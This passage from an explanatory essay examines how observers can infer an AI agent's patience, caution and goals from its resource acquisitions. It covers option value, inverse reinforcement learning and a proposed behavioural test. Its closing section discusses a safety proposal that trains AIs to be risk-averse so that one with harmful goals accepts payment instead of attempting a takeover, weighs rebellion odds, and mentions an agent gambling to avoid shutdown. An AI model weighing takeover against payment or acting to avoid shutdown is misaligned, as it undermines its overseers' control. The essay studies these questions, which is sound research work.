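Sozou's result gives the hyperbolic form exactly when the agent's uncertainty has a particular shape. If λ is the hazard rate in continuous time, and the agent's belief about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its probability of surviving to time t is

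∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

Other beliefs about the hazard rate give different discount functions. For instance, if the agent thinks every rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

An agent that discounts hyperbolically breaks even on the server at k ≈ 0.17. It expects about a 15% chance of being replaced in the first period, compared with 9.35% for the agent that knows its hazard. If it survives, the chance it expects in each later period falls, dropping below 4% by the twentieth. An observer who offered it a choice between a reward now and a larger one next period would judge it much less patient than an observer who watched it decide whether to acquire the server. Both would be right about the behaviour they saw, but a single γ can't describe both behaviours.

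Fedus and colleagues built a test environment, Pathworld, in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, but the agent risks dying at every step. The risk is constant within an episode and is drawn anew for each episode from a distribution the agent can't observe. An agent that discounted hyperbolically with the right k estimated the value of each path almost perfectly. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.975 estimated the values badly but chose the same path, so an observer who saw only the choice couldn't tell which kind of agent had made it.

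In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) examined whether perceived risk explains discounting in people. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between hypothetical sums of money now and 1,000 yen after delays of between a week and 25 years, and to say how sure they were that they would get the delayed money. Confidence fell hyperbolically with delay, much as Sozou's account requires, and students whose confidence fell faster also discounted more steeply. But the researchers also estimated how strongly each student marked down a reward for a given loss of confidence, and this did not correlate significantly with discounting. They concluded that caution about the future doesn't account for discounting and that people also dislike waiting itself. With so few students and no real money, the missing correlation is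 weak evidence. The method is more useful than the result, because asking an agent what it expects, as well as what it prefers, is one way to distinguish h from β.

### Paying to decide later

Choosing between the archive tool and the deletion tool is also an investment decision. An agent that archives the old records gives up any gain from deleting them today in return for being able to delete them later. Economists first analysed this exchange for wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and its future costs are uncertain. In a related analysis published the same year, Henry used the term "irreversibility effect" for the finding that a decision-maker has a stronger reason to put off a step it can't take back when it expects to learn more.

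Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the reasoning with a two-period model. Developing now fixes the choice for both periods, while preserving now leaves it open until the second period, when the decision-maker learns what each option is worth. Someone who waits can then choose the more valuable option in each possible case. The average value of those choices is never less than the larger of the two options' average values, because the decision-maker can always choose as they would have without the new information. An analyst who simply picks the option with the larger average value ignores this benefit of waiting.

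Suppose that deleting the records frees storage worth 10 to the agent at once. Next period an audit ends. If the auditors don't want the records, having deleted them is worth another 100, because the agent can close the whole database. If they do want them, the deletion costs the agent 60. The two outcomes are equally likely. The agent can instead archive the records and wait for the result, in which case it loses the 10 but can still delete the records in time to gain the 100 if the auditors don't want them. A risk-neutral agent values the options as follows:

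- Delete now: 10 + γ × (½ × 100 − ½ × 60) = 10 + 20γ
- Archive, then decide: γ × (½ × 100 + ½ × 0) = 50γ

Archiving is better when 50γ exceeds 10 + 20γ, that is, when γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.9, archiving is worth 45 and immediate deletion is worth 28. An agent that chooses the reversible tool here shows that it cares at least a little about the next period and expects to learn something by then. Its choice is not evidence of risk aversion, because the calculation uses only averages.

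The bound depends heavily on how long the agent has to wait for its payoff. If deleting after the audit delayed the payoff of 100 by one more period, archiving would be worth 50γ² and would beat immediate deletion only if γ were above about 0.69. An observer who knew the payoffs but not their timing could badly misjudge the agent's patience.

At γ = 1, the agent in the example gets 50 by archiving and 30 by deleting now, so the option value is 20. Environmental economists usually measure quasi-option value instead, which is the value of the information to an agent that has already decided not to act today. That is 30 here, because such an agent would get 50 with the audit's result and 20 without it. The two measures differ by the 10 of storage that the agent gives up by waiting. Fisher argues that they are formally equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit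 analysis, cites later work by Traeger (2014) showing that they are related but distinct, and the difference of 10 in the example supports this.

Dixit and Pindyck made the investment version widely known with their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In the simplest case, which Fisher reproduces, a firm can build a factory at a cost it can never recover. The price of the factory's product will rise or fall next year and then stay at its new level. A firm that builds now gives up the chance to see the new price before deciding, and it should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost.

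This weakens the earlier inference from an agent that declines to buy a server. Suppose the server still saves 12 in the first period, but its saving in each of the other 19 will be either 20 or 4, depending on rents. The two are equally likely, and the agent will learn which at the end of the first period. The average saving is still 12, so a calculation based on the average gives the same break-even γ of 0.907. But an agent with γ = 0.95 expects to gain about 46 by buying now and about 65 by renting for one period and then buying only if the saving turns out to be 20. Every risk-neutral agent that discounts at all does better by waiting, so an observer learns nothing about such an agent's patience when it declines to buy today. The observer has to see whether it buys after the saving turns out to be 20, when buying requires a γ above about 0.84.

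The case for waiting depends partly on information arriving whatever the agent does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. But an agent may have to act to learn. If nobody knows which programs use an old database, the quickest way to find out may be to switch it off, and in that case the agent learns nothing by waiting.

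Delay can also do damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but allows warming that may be irreversible. An agent that finds a leaked password in a public file has a similar problem. Deleting the file at once, without investigating who needs it, is not a sign of impatience, because someone could misuse the password while the agent investigates.

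The irreversibility effect also depends on how willing the agent is to accept uneven benefits over time, known as its elasticity of intertemporal substitution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise but fails when this elasticity is low. An agent with a low elasticity may take the 10 now if archiving would leave it with nothing this period, even though it gives full weight to the future.

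Estimates of option value vary considerably. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that the cost of committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement. There is no reason to expect a typical figure for software agents either, because the value depends on what the agent can learn and how soon.

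### Separating patience from caution

An agent may prefer a reversible tool because it is averse to risk or because it expects to learn more before committing. People naturally read the preference as caution, and economic vocabulary encourages this because an older concept, which depends on risk aversion, is also called option value. Fisher notes that this older option value can be negative, while the kind that Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced never is. To find out which of the two an agent is responding to, an observer can remove the prospect of learning and see whether the agent still prefers the reversible tool.

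Suppose the audit's result will stay secret, so the agent learns nothing useful before it has to decide. Deleting now is still worth 10 + 20γ to a risk-neutral agent, deleting next period is worth 20γ, and never deleting is worth 0. The agent therefore deletes now, whatever its γ.

A sufficiently risk-averse agent won't. Economists often model risk aversion with a utility of −e^(−ax), where x is the agent's total gain and a is its degree of aversion. This is called constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. Take an agent with a = 0.02 and γ = 1. Deleting gives it a total of 110 or −50, and its expected utility is

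−½(e^(−2.2) + e^(1)) ≈ −1.41.

Leaving the records alone gives it a higher utility, −1, so it declines the gamble. It considers the gamble as bad as a certain loss of about 17, even though the gamble gains 30 on average.

| Agent | Waiting will reveal the result | There is nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, γ below 1/3 | Deletes now | Deletes now |
| Risk-neutral, γ above 1/3 | Archives and waits | Deletes now |
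| Risk-averse (a = 0.02), γ = 1 | Archives and waits | Never deletes |

An observer can tell all three agents apart only by seeing both situations. The second and third agents look the same in the first situation, and the first and second agents look the same in the second situation.

The test can still miss risk aversion. An agent whose risk aversion, a, is below about 0.0104 deletes in the second situation, just as a risk-neutral agent does. Impatience can also hide risk aversion, because the possible loss of 60 lies in the future and an impatient agent gives it little weight. If we apply the same aversion of 0.02 to discounted totals, an agent with a γ between about 0.25 and 0.64 archives when there is something to learn and deletes when there isn't, just as a patient, risk-neutral agent does.

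Varying the size of the loss gives a finer measure. With γ = 1 and nothing to learn, a risk-neutral agent should delete as long as the possible loss is below 120, while the agent with an aversion of 0.02 should stop at about 42. The loss at which an agent stops deleting therefore indicates its attitude to risk, provided that it believes the odds are even. A risk-neutral agent will also refuse the original gamble if it thinks the good outcome has less than about a 31% chance, so the observer needs to know the agent's beliefs before calling a refusal cautious. The agent also has to believe that no information is coming, because it may wait if it suspects that the audit's result will leak.

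### Stockpiles and open options

Besides durable equipment and reversible tools, an agent may acquire more of something than it needs today. Economists call this precautionary saving when the agent does it because the future is uncertain. Kimball (1990) introduced the term "prudence" for the disposition behind it, which differs from both patience and risk aversion.

Suppose an agent has 100 computing credits this period and will receive more next period. Saved credits keep their value, and the agent doesn't discount future benefits. Its benefit in each period is the logarithm of the credits it uses, so each extra credit helps less than the one before. If it knows it will have 100 credits for useful work next period, it saves nothing, because its credits are already evenly spread. Now suppose unavoidable maintenance will leave it with either 50 or 150 credits next period, with equal probability.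 The average is still 100, but the agent now saves about 11 credits, because an extra credit would help so much if it were left with only 50.

An agent with γ = 0.8 would save about 2 credits under the same uncertainty. If it were certain of 100, it would want to borrow about 11 from the next period. An observer who overlooked the uncertainty and attributed the saving to patience would infer a γ above 1 for both agents, about 1.25 for the first and 1.05 for the second. The second agent is fairly impatient and saves only because it doesn't know what it will need.

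Risk aversion isn't enough to produce such a stockpile. If each extra credit were worth less than the one before by the same fixed amount, the agent would be risk-averse but would save nothing extra, because a spare credit's lower value in the good case would exactly offset its higher value in the bad case. Prudence requires the value of an extra credit to rise faster as credits run short than it falls as they become plentiful. An agent that keeps no reserve may therefore still be risk-averse.

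The logarithm in the example also sets both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* separates the two. For agents whose aversion to a gamble of fixed size declines as they become richer, the precautionary motive is always stronger than risk aversion, by an amount that depends on their willingness to accept uneven consumption. Two agents with the same attitude to risk can therefore build reserves of different sizes, even if they face the same uncertainty.

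An agent may also be unsure what it will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will later pick one. To someone who already knows what they will pick, a menu of two dishes is worth only as much as their favourite of the two. Kreps allowed the two-dish menu to be worth more than either dish alone, and showed that a person who chooses in this way behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. An AI agent could actually have this uncertainty, because its operator might give it new instructions or retrain it.

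Uncertainty of this kind can also look like patience. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that uncertainty about future preferences can, under certain conditions, raise the value of keeping an asset just as a lower discount rate on its future benefits would. An agent that looks after a resource it has no present use for may be unusually farsighted, or it may just think it might want the resource later.

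The standard models built on Kreps's idea also cannot distinguish tastes from beliefs, as Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. Suppose an agent has a licence for one tool and will pay up to 4.5 to add a second, which it may want next period. If γ = 0.9, it might expect a 50% chance of wanting the second tool and a gain of 10 if it does, or a 10% chance and a gain of 50. To separate tastes from beliefs, Sadowski lets the choice of menu depend on conditions that an observer can also see. For example, if the agent pays for the second tool only when an audit is due, the observer can begin to work out what it expects an audit to require.

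Watching which tool the agent later uses also helps. If it faces the same situation many times and uses the second tool half the time, the observer can set the probability at 50%, assuming the agent correctly predicted how often it would use that tool. But a γ of 0.9 with a gain of 10 and a γ of 0.6 with a gain of 15 both give a price of 4.5, so the observer still can't tell how patient the agent is without knowing how much it values the tool.

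## What can be recovered from behaviour when the goal is unknown

Not knowing how much an agent values a thing also undermines the inference from buying the server that costs 100 and saves 12 in each of 20 periods. An agent with γ = 0.95 values the savings at about 146 and buys. An agent with γ = 0.3 values them at only about 5, but it may also want servers for their own sake. If having this one is worth a little over 233 to it in every period, including the savings, the discounted total is just over 100. It therefore buys too, and someone who sees only the purchase cannot tell the two agents apart.

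The earlier conclusion that a buyer must have a γ above about 0.907 depends on the assumption that it wanted the server only for the savings. Without that assumption, any γ above 0 is consistent with the purchase. The server justifies its price at γ = 0.95 if having it is worth 8.2 a period, at γ = 0.5 if it is worth 100, and at γ = 0.1 if it is worth 900. A purchase therefore sets a lower bound on γ only if the observer can set an upper bound on how much the agent values what it bought.

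### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Economists have studied this problem as the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models, and machine-learning researchers have studied it, mostly separately, as inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review both fields and show that they use nearly the same mathematics. Both start from a record of the situations an agent faced and what it chose, assume that the agent was maximising a discounted sum of rewards, and infer the rewards. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train a system from demonstrations. Neither group is usually trying to estimate the discount factor, so both often assume a value for it.

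A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it would fit enough data on behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that rewards are generally not identifiable. A constant reward function fits any behaviour, because every action is optimal if all outcomes are worth the same to the agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a less trivial example, in which an observer who knows the agent's single best action in each state can explain the behaviour by giving that action any positive reward and all the others zero. Ng and Russell's method chooses the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose among the candidates, but it is not evidence that the chosen one is true.

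An agent that is slightly inconsistent reveals more than one that always takes its best action, because the frequencies of its choices show how much it prefers one action to another. In the standard model of such an agent, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's total value (its present reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows) and λ measures how noisy the agent is. If the agent buys 80% of the time and declines otherwise, the odds are 4 to 1, so buying must be worth λ × ln 4, or about 1.4λ, more than declining.

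This still isn't enough. With three states and two actions in each, an observer can measure three independent frequencies, but the reward function consists of six numbers. Cao and colleagues describe exactly what is left open. Let π(a|s) be the observed frequency of action a in state s, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state)

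produces precisely the observed behaviour, and v(s) is how well off the agent is in state s. The observer can choose v freely. So even a perfect record of behaviour in one environment doesn't show how much the agent values being in a state such as "owns a working server".

The formula also shows why γ is not identifiable. If v is zero everywhere, the last two terms vanish, along with γ, leaving f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s). An agent with this reward function behaves in the observed way whether its γ is 0, 0.5 or 0.99. It is equally well off in every state, so it chooses acts only for their immediate reward, and its patience makes no difference. Rawat and Rust mention the same reward function as a trivial estimate that fits any behaviour perfectly, and trace the general negative result in economics to work that includes Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

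An observer who applies a standard method without checking its assumptions may recover only those assumptions. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods, which are popular in inverse reinforcement learning, tacitly assume that the agent is myopic. The output of those methods therefore could not be evidence that an agent is myopic.

An agent can get rewards and penalties from ownership that have no effect on its behaviour. Suppose the investor also gets a reward of 47.5 for buying a server that lasts forever, then a penalty of 2.5 in every later period. At γ = 0.95 the discounted penalties add up to 47.5, so they cancel the reward and the agent behaves as it did before. Any state can be given a bonus for entering it and a matching penalty for having been there. Machine-learning researchers call such changes potential-based reward shaping.

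A change in the environment can reveal hidden differences of this kind. If each server now had a 50% chance of failing in each period, the burden would usually be short, but the thrill would be as large as before. The agent would then pay about 43 more for a server than an agent that cared only about savings. (If the agent also lost 50 at each failure, the terms would cancel again at any failure rate.) Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots from demonstrations. When two legs were disabled, a robot trained with a reward tied to its original body failed completely, while one trained with a reward that the method had separated from the body's mechanics found a new way to crawl.

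### Restrictions that identify the discount factor

Economists can often infer more by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Lee and colleagues (2026), for example, studied readers of serial fiction and assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero from then on. If γ and the transition probabilities are also known, the choice frequencies determine all the other rewards. For the server, the anchor might be declining to buy. But Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor reward still fits the behaviour perfectly, while its inferred rewards are wrong and its predictions for new situations may be too. Setting the reward for declining to zero would be such a mistake if the agent had another use for the 100.

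Anchoring recovers rewards when γ is known. To recover γ, the observer needs something that changes the agent's future prospects but not its present reward. Economists call the assumption that it has no effect on the present reward an exclusion restriction. The difference in value between buying and declining is

(difference in present reward) + γ × (difference in future value).

If two situations offer the same present reward, any difference in an agent's behaviour between them must come from future rewards. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 ignores future rewards, so it would behave the same way in both.

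An announced end date can reveal an agent's discount factor, γ, even if the observer doesn't know how much the agent values what it buys. Suppose an agent will pay at most 9 for a server that it can use for one period, with the benefit arriving at the end of that period. It might have γ = 0.9 and value each period's use at 10, or γ = 0.3 and value it at 30. Now the operator extends the project so that the agent can use the server for a second period, and nothing else changes. The patient agent will pay up to 17.1, because the second period adds 8.1, while the impatient one will pay only 11.7, because the second period adds 2.7. In each case, dividing the amount the second period adds by the 9 for the first gives γ.

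The calculation still assumes that using the server is worth as much in the second period as in the first. If the agent expects its workload to double, an offer of 17.1 implies a γ of 0.45, not 0.9. The observer no longer has to assume how much the agent values the server, only how that value changes over time, which is a weaker assumption.

The agent's beliefs matter as well. Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord (2020) with showing that γ is identifiable under certain restrictions on rewards if the agent's beliefs about what will happen are correct, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Researchers can sometimes assume the rewards instead and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server in professional tennis wants only to win the game, and inferred what each player believed about where to aim.

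Even a valid exclusion restriction may leave more than one discount factor γ that fits an agent's behaviour. Suppose an operator offers an agent a loan of 20 computing credits next period, to be repaid in full the period after, and the agent would pay up to 3.2 credits now for the offer. Then 20γ − 20γ² = 3.2, which holds for both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.2 puts a low value on the offer because the loan is a period away, while an agent with γ = 0.8 does so because it minds the repayment almost as much as it likes the loan. A second loan with different dates would distinguish the two.

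### Several environments, several agents

Cao and colleagues prove that two records of behaviour can be enough to recover the reward function even when one record is not. Suppose two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. Each agent's record alone is compatible with a family of reward functions, one for every choice of v. If the agents' actions have sufficiently varied effects, the two families share at most one reward function, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

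The theorem assumes that the observer knows both discount factors, the transition probabilities and the noise level λ. It therefore recovers the goal only when patience is already known, whereas an observer of an agent's acquisitions wants to infer patience without knowing the goal. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows exactly how often each agent takes each action. When the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in these frequencies can produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

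An end date can take the place of the second agent. At its last decision, an agent considers only the present reward and the final reward it receives when the project ends. One step earlier it also considers the last step, and so on, so a single agent shows several planning horizons over time. Cao and colleagues show that this too can determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time and the observer knows the final reward. In an environment without chance, a horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough if the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every other state within d steps. They again treat γ as known.

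In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. They consider several agents that share a reward function but discount future rewards differently, and try to recover that function and every discount factor together. Each additional agent adds a discount factor and a set of state values to solve for, but it adds even more equations, so wrong guesses about the discount factors become harder to reconcile with the behaviour.

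They tested this in three small environments. In one, agents choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With three agents, they tried about a million combinations of discount factors at intervals of 0.01, and in each environment only the true combination was compatible with any reward function. With two agents in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks.

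Rawat and Rust overstate this work when they summarise it as showing that different planning horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. The result for three agents comes from a search in three environments, not a general proof, and it relied on exact knowledge of the agents' behaviour. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values. For many purposes the order would be enough, since it shows which agent is more patient. A bigger obstacle is finding agents that certainly share a goal but differ in patience. Copies of one AI system with the same instructions may well share a goal, but they probably share a discount factor too.

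All of these results assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that discount in other ways, including hyperbolically. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which an agent never changes its mind just because time has passed. In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for a reward of −16, and then receive a benefit of 30. It weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan seems worthwhile. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home instead.

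If the agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, it buys the membership, a durable resource, and never uses it. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would probably mistake the agent for a collector that valued the membership for its own sake. If the agent does foresee the change, it won't buy, and may seem uninterested in fitness. There are therefore several reasonable definitions of what a hyperbolic agent would do, and the observer has to choose one before inferring anything.

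Skalse and Abate prove that observing agents that don't discount exponentially doesn't generally provide enough information about their rewards to work out what would be optimal for them. The result covers agents that give full weight to the next n steps and none to anything later. This matters for AI agents because a fixed limit on how far ahead a system plans is a natural engineering choice. Such an agent has a planning horizon but no discount factor γ, and an algorithm designed to estimate γ will still return a value.

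### Learning an agent's attitude to risk

The methods described so far assume the agent is risk-neutral, so they attribute a risk-averse agent's caution to its goal. For example, if an agent avoids a fragile server because it dislikes gambles, these methods will suggest that it dislikes that kind of server.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models risk attitude separately from reward. The agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps, applies a utility function U to the total, and maximises the expected value of U. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U flattens as the total grows, and risk-seeking if U gets steeper. When nothing in the environment is random, U has no effect on what the agent does, so we cannot infer its attitude to risk from its choices there, however many we observe.

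An agent of this kind may also act differently in the same state, depending on what it has gained so far. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take a guaranteed €50 over a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing if they have no winnings yet, but to take the gamble if they already have €1,000. When they asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step problem, ten gave answers that depended on their earlier winnings. The sample is tiny, but the result shows why an observer should record what an agent already holds as well as what it chooses.

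Observing the agent in one environment is again not enough, because even if the observer knows the reward function, many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, and some of them lead to entirely different choices once the odds or the rewards change. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function becomes identifiable if the observer sees the agent's optimal behaviour under every possible combination of odds and rewards. No experiment could provide that, but each new environment rules out some candidates. They leave open the harder problem of learning the reward function and the utility function together. Their model also doesn't include discounting, so it can't be used on its own to separate caution from patience.

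Coherent risk measures offer an alternative to utility functions for representing caution. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) uses these measures, which turn an uncertain loss into a single number and satisfy four conditions. A plan that never loses more than another must not count as riskier. Adding a fixed loss must raise the number by that amount, and doubling every loss must double it. The number for two losses combined must not exceed the sum of the numbers for each, which favours diversification. One well-known coherent risk measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. At a share of 100% it is the ordinary average, and smaller shares represent more cautious agents.

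In the earlier example, an agent chooses whether to delete records when it has nothing to learn by waiting. Deleting them leads to a gain of 110 or a loss of 50, with equal probability. An agent that averages over only the worst 70% of outcomes gives the loss a weight of about 0.71, because the loss makes up 50 of those 70 percentage points. The average is then a loss of about 4, so the agent leaves the records alone. A risk-neutral agent that believed the loss had a 71% chance would make the same choice.

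The match arises because every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the ordinary average under the worst of some set of probability distributions. The same agent can therefore be described either as cautious or as unsure of the odds and preparing for the worst. Convincing evidence that the odds are even should change the choice of an agent that was only misinformed, but not of one that is averse to risk. An observer who can't supply such evidence can't tell whether the choice reflects the agent's preferences or its beliefs.

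Changing the size of the stakes helps show which model of caution fits. An agent with a coherent risk measure makes the same choice whether the amounts are 110 and 50 or 55 and 25. The agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.02, described earlier, refuses the original gamble but accepts the half-size one.

Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the method inferred driving styles ranging from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. It also predicted the participants' driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. But the researchers had set the task themselves, which gave them a large advantage over an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants.

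*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, mentioned earlier, comes closer to that observer's problem because it treats the agent's costs, risk measure and discount factor as all unknown. The questioner asks the agent to show its best course of action in a series of environments, and can choose each new environment based on earlier answers. The method eliminates candidates from a finite list, so it can succeed only if the true combination is on the list.

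### A test in four parts

Most of these results improve when the observer can change the environment and watch again. Rawat and Rust call such experiments a luxury, since economists can rarely rerun someone's life with one price changed. An operator can come close to this with an AI agent by restarting it from the same point with one condition changed. The operator could vary four things, one at a time: the price of a durable resource, the announced end date, the usefulness of the resource, and the arrival of information. This design and its figures are extrapolated from the theorems and do not come from a published paper.

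The first thing to recover is the most the agent will pay for the server, because the other parts rely on it. This limit can be found by raising the price until the agent stops buying. If the agent is noisy, the limit is the price at which it buys half the time, and how often it buys at other prices reveals λ. For instance, an agent that buys half the time at 146 and 88% of the time at 126 has a λ of about 10. The limit measures only the present value of having the server, so a limit of 146 fits both the investor and a collector with γ = 0.3 to whom the server is worth 341 a period.

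Next, the operator keeps everything else fixed and announces that the project will end sooner. The table adds a third agent, the planner, which gives full weight to the next 12 periods and none to later ones.

| Agent | Highest price, 20 periods | 12 periods | 5 periods | 20 periods, but no work for the server | 20 periods, savings doubled to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor: γ = 0.95, wants only the savings | 146 | 105 | 52 | 0 | 293 |
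| Collector: γ = 0.3, also values ownership at 329 a period | 146 | 146 | 146 | 141 | 151 |
| Planner: looks 12 periods ahead, wants only the savings | 144 | 144 | 60 | 0 | 288 |

If the server is equally valuable in every period, dividing the price for 20 periods by the price for 5 gives 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ for any exponential discounter, however much it values the server. The ratio is about 2.8 for the investor and almost exactly 1 for the collector. We can therefore estimate an agent's discount factor from how the price changes with the end date, without knowing the agent's goal.

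An observer can't identify the type of discounting from only two dates. The planner's ratio is 2.4, which an observer could mistakenly attribute to exponential discounting with a γ of about 0.92. More dates show how much each extra period adds to the price. For an exponential discounter, each addition is γ times the one before. For a hyperbolic discounter, the additions shrink quickly at first and slowly later. For the planner, they are equal up to the twelfth period and zero after that.

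Changing the announced end date does not distinguish an impatient agent from one that expects to be replaced. To separate the two, the observer needs the guarantee of continued operation discussed earlier. The test also fails if the agent doubts the announcement, or if it wants the project to do well after its own part ends. In either case, shortening the schedule changes the agent's offer too little, and the observer will underestimate its patience.

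Varying the server's usefulness separates its value to the agent's goal from any attachment the agent has to the server itself. When the operator tells the agent that the server will have no work to do, the investor and the planner offer nothing, while the collector still offers 141. Doubling the savings adds about 146 to the investor's offer but only 5 to the collector's. The size of that increase depends on γ and not on the attachment, so it provides a second estimate of γ, which should agree with the one from the end dates. If the two disagree, the agent doesn't fit the model, and the observer shouldn't trust either estimate.

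However, an agent that pays for a server its known task doesn't need may not want the server for its own sake. It may expect new instructions that would give the server a use, or hope to sell it. The operator can rule out a sale by making the server non-transferable, but can't easily rule out uses that only the agent has thought of. This part of the test isolates the value the agent places on the server beyond the known task, and some of that may be option value rather than a final goal.

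The last part uses the choice between deleting the old records now and archiving them until the audit ends. With the same payoffs as before, a risk-neutral agent archives the records only if γⁿ is more than 1/3, where n is the number of periods until the audit ends. The investor would wait up to 21 periods, and an agent with γ = 0.3 wouldn't wait even one. The operator can postpone the audit step by step until the agent prefers to delete the records immediately.

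Risk aversion makes an agent wait longer. At γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent would wait for up to 10 periods, while one with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.02 would wait for up to 13. An observer who ignored risk would estimate the risk-averse agent's γ at about 0.92. The observer should therefore estimate γ from the end dates, where nothing is random, and attribute any extra waiting to risk aversion. If an agent still refuses to delete when the result will stay secret, it may be averse to risk, pessimistic about the audit, or attached to the records as a collector is to servers. Evidence about the odds can rule out pessimism. If the audit is made harmless, deletion can only bring gains, so continued refusal would suggest attachment.

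Every part of the test assumes that the agent's goal stays the same while the terms change. The theorem of Cao and colleagues likewise requires one reward function across both environments. An AI agent that takes its goal from written instructions may read an announcement that the project will end on Friday as an instruction to hurry, which would change its goal as well as the terms. The operator can check for this by announcing the new date when the agent has no acquisition to make and seeing whether its other behaviour changes.

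## Whether patience and caution are separate from the goal

The four-part test treats an agent's patience and caution as separate from its goal. In expected utility theory, however, an agent's caution about a resource depends entirely on how much it values different amounts of that resource. An agent that needs only a fixed amount will look cautious because of its goal.

Suppose three agents can each choose between 40 credits for certain and a coin toss for 100 credits or nothing. The first has a job that takes exactly 40 credits and has no use for more. It takes the certain 40 because that guarantees success, while the toss gives it only a half chance. The second has a job that takes 100 credits, so it gambles because it can succeed only by winning the toss. An agent that would be shut down unless it reached 100 credits would gamble for the same reason. The third turns each credit into one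 paperclip and wants as many paperclips as possible on average. It also gambles, because the toss yields an average of 50 credits.

The first two agents both maximise their chance of finishing a job and differ only in how much the job requires. An observer might still call the first risk-averse and the second risk-seeking, and the third agent risk-neutral.

### What a sure 40 reveals

One AI safety proposal depends on the fact that AIs with very different goals can be equally cautious. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, whatever they ultimately value. The hope is that an AI with a harmful goal would then accept a small, likely payment instead of attempting a takeover that might fail.

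The recommended utility function is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth. It gives the agent constant absolute risk aversion, as in the earlier example of deleting records. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that, with α = 0.01 per dollar, the agent values an even chance of $100 the same as about $38 for certain. Suppose this agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a promised payment has a 51% chance of arriving. It will cooperate for a payment of about $394, however much it could win by rebelling. A risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs would want more than 98% of what it could win by rebelling.

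If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1, an agent that takes $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing must give the $40 a utility of at least 0.5. The first $40 therefore adds at least as much utility as the next $60. Forethought warns against reading more into such differences, because they describe the agent's preferences among gambles and don't imply that it would work less hard for the next $60. The choice also doesn't show whether the agent wants the money for paperclips, for research or for following instructions.

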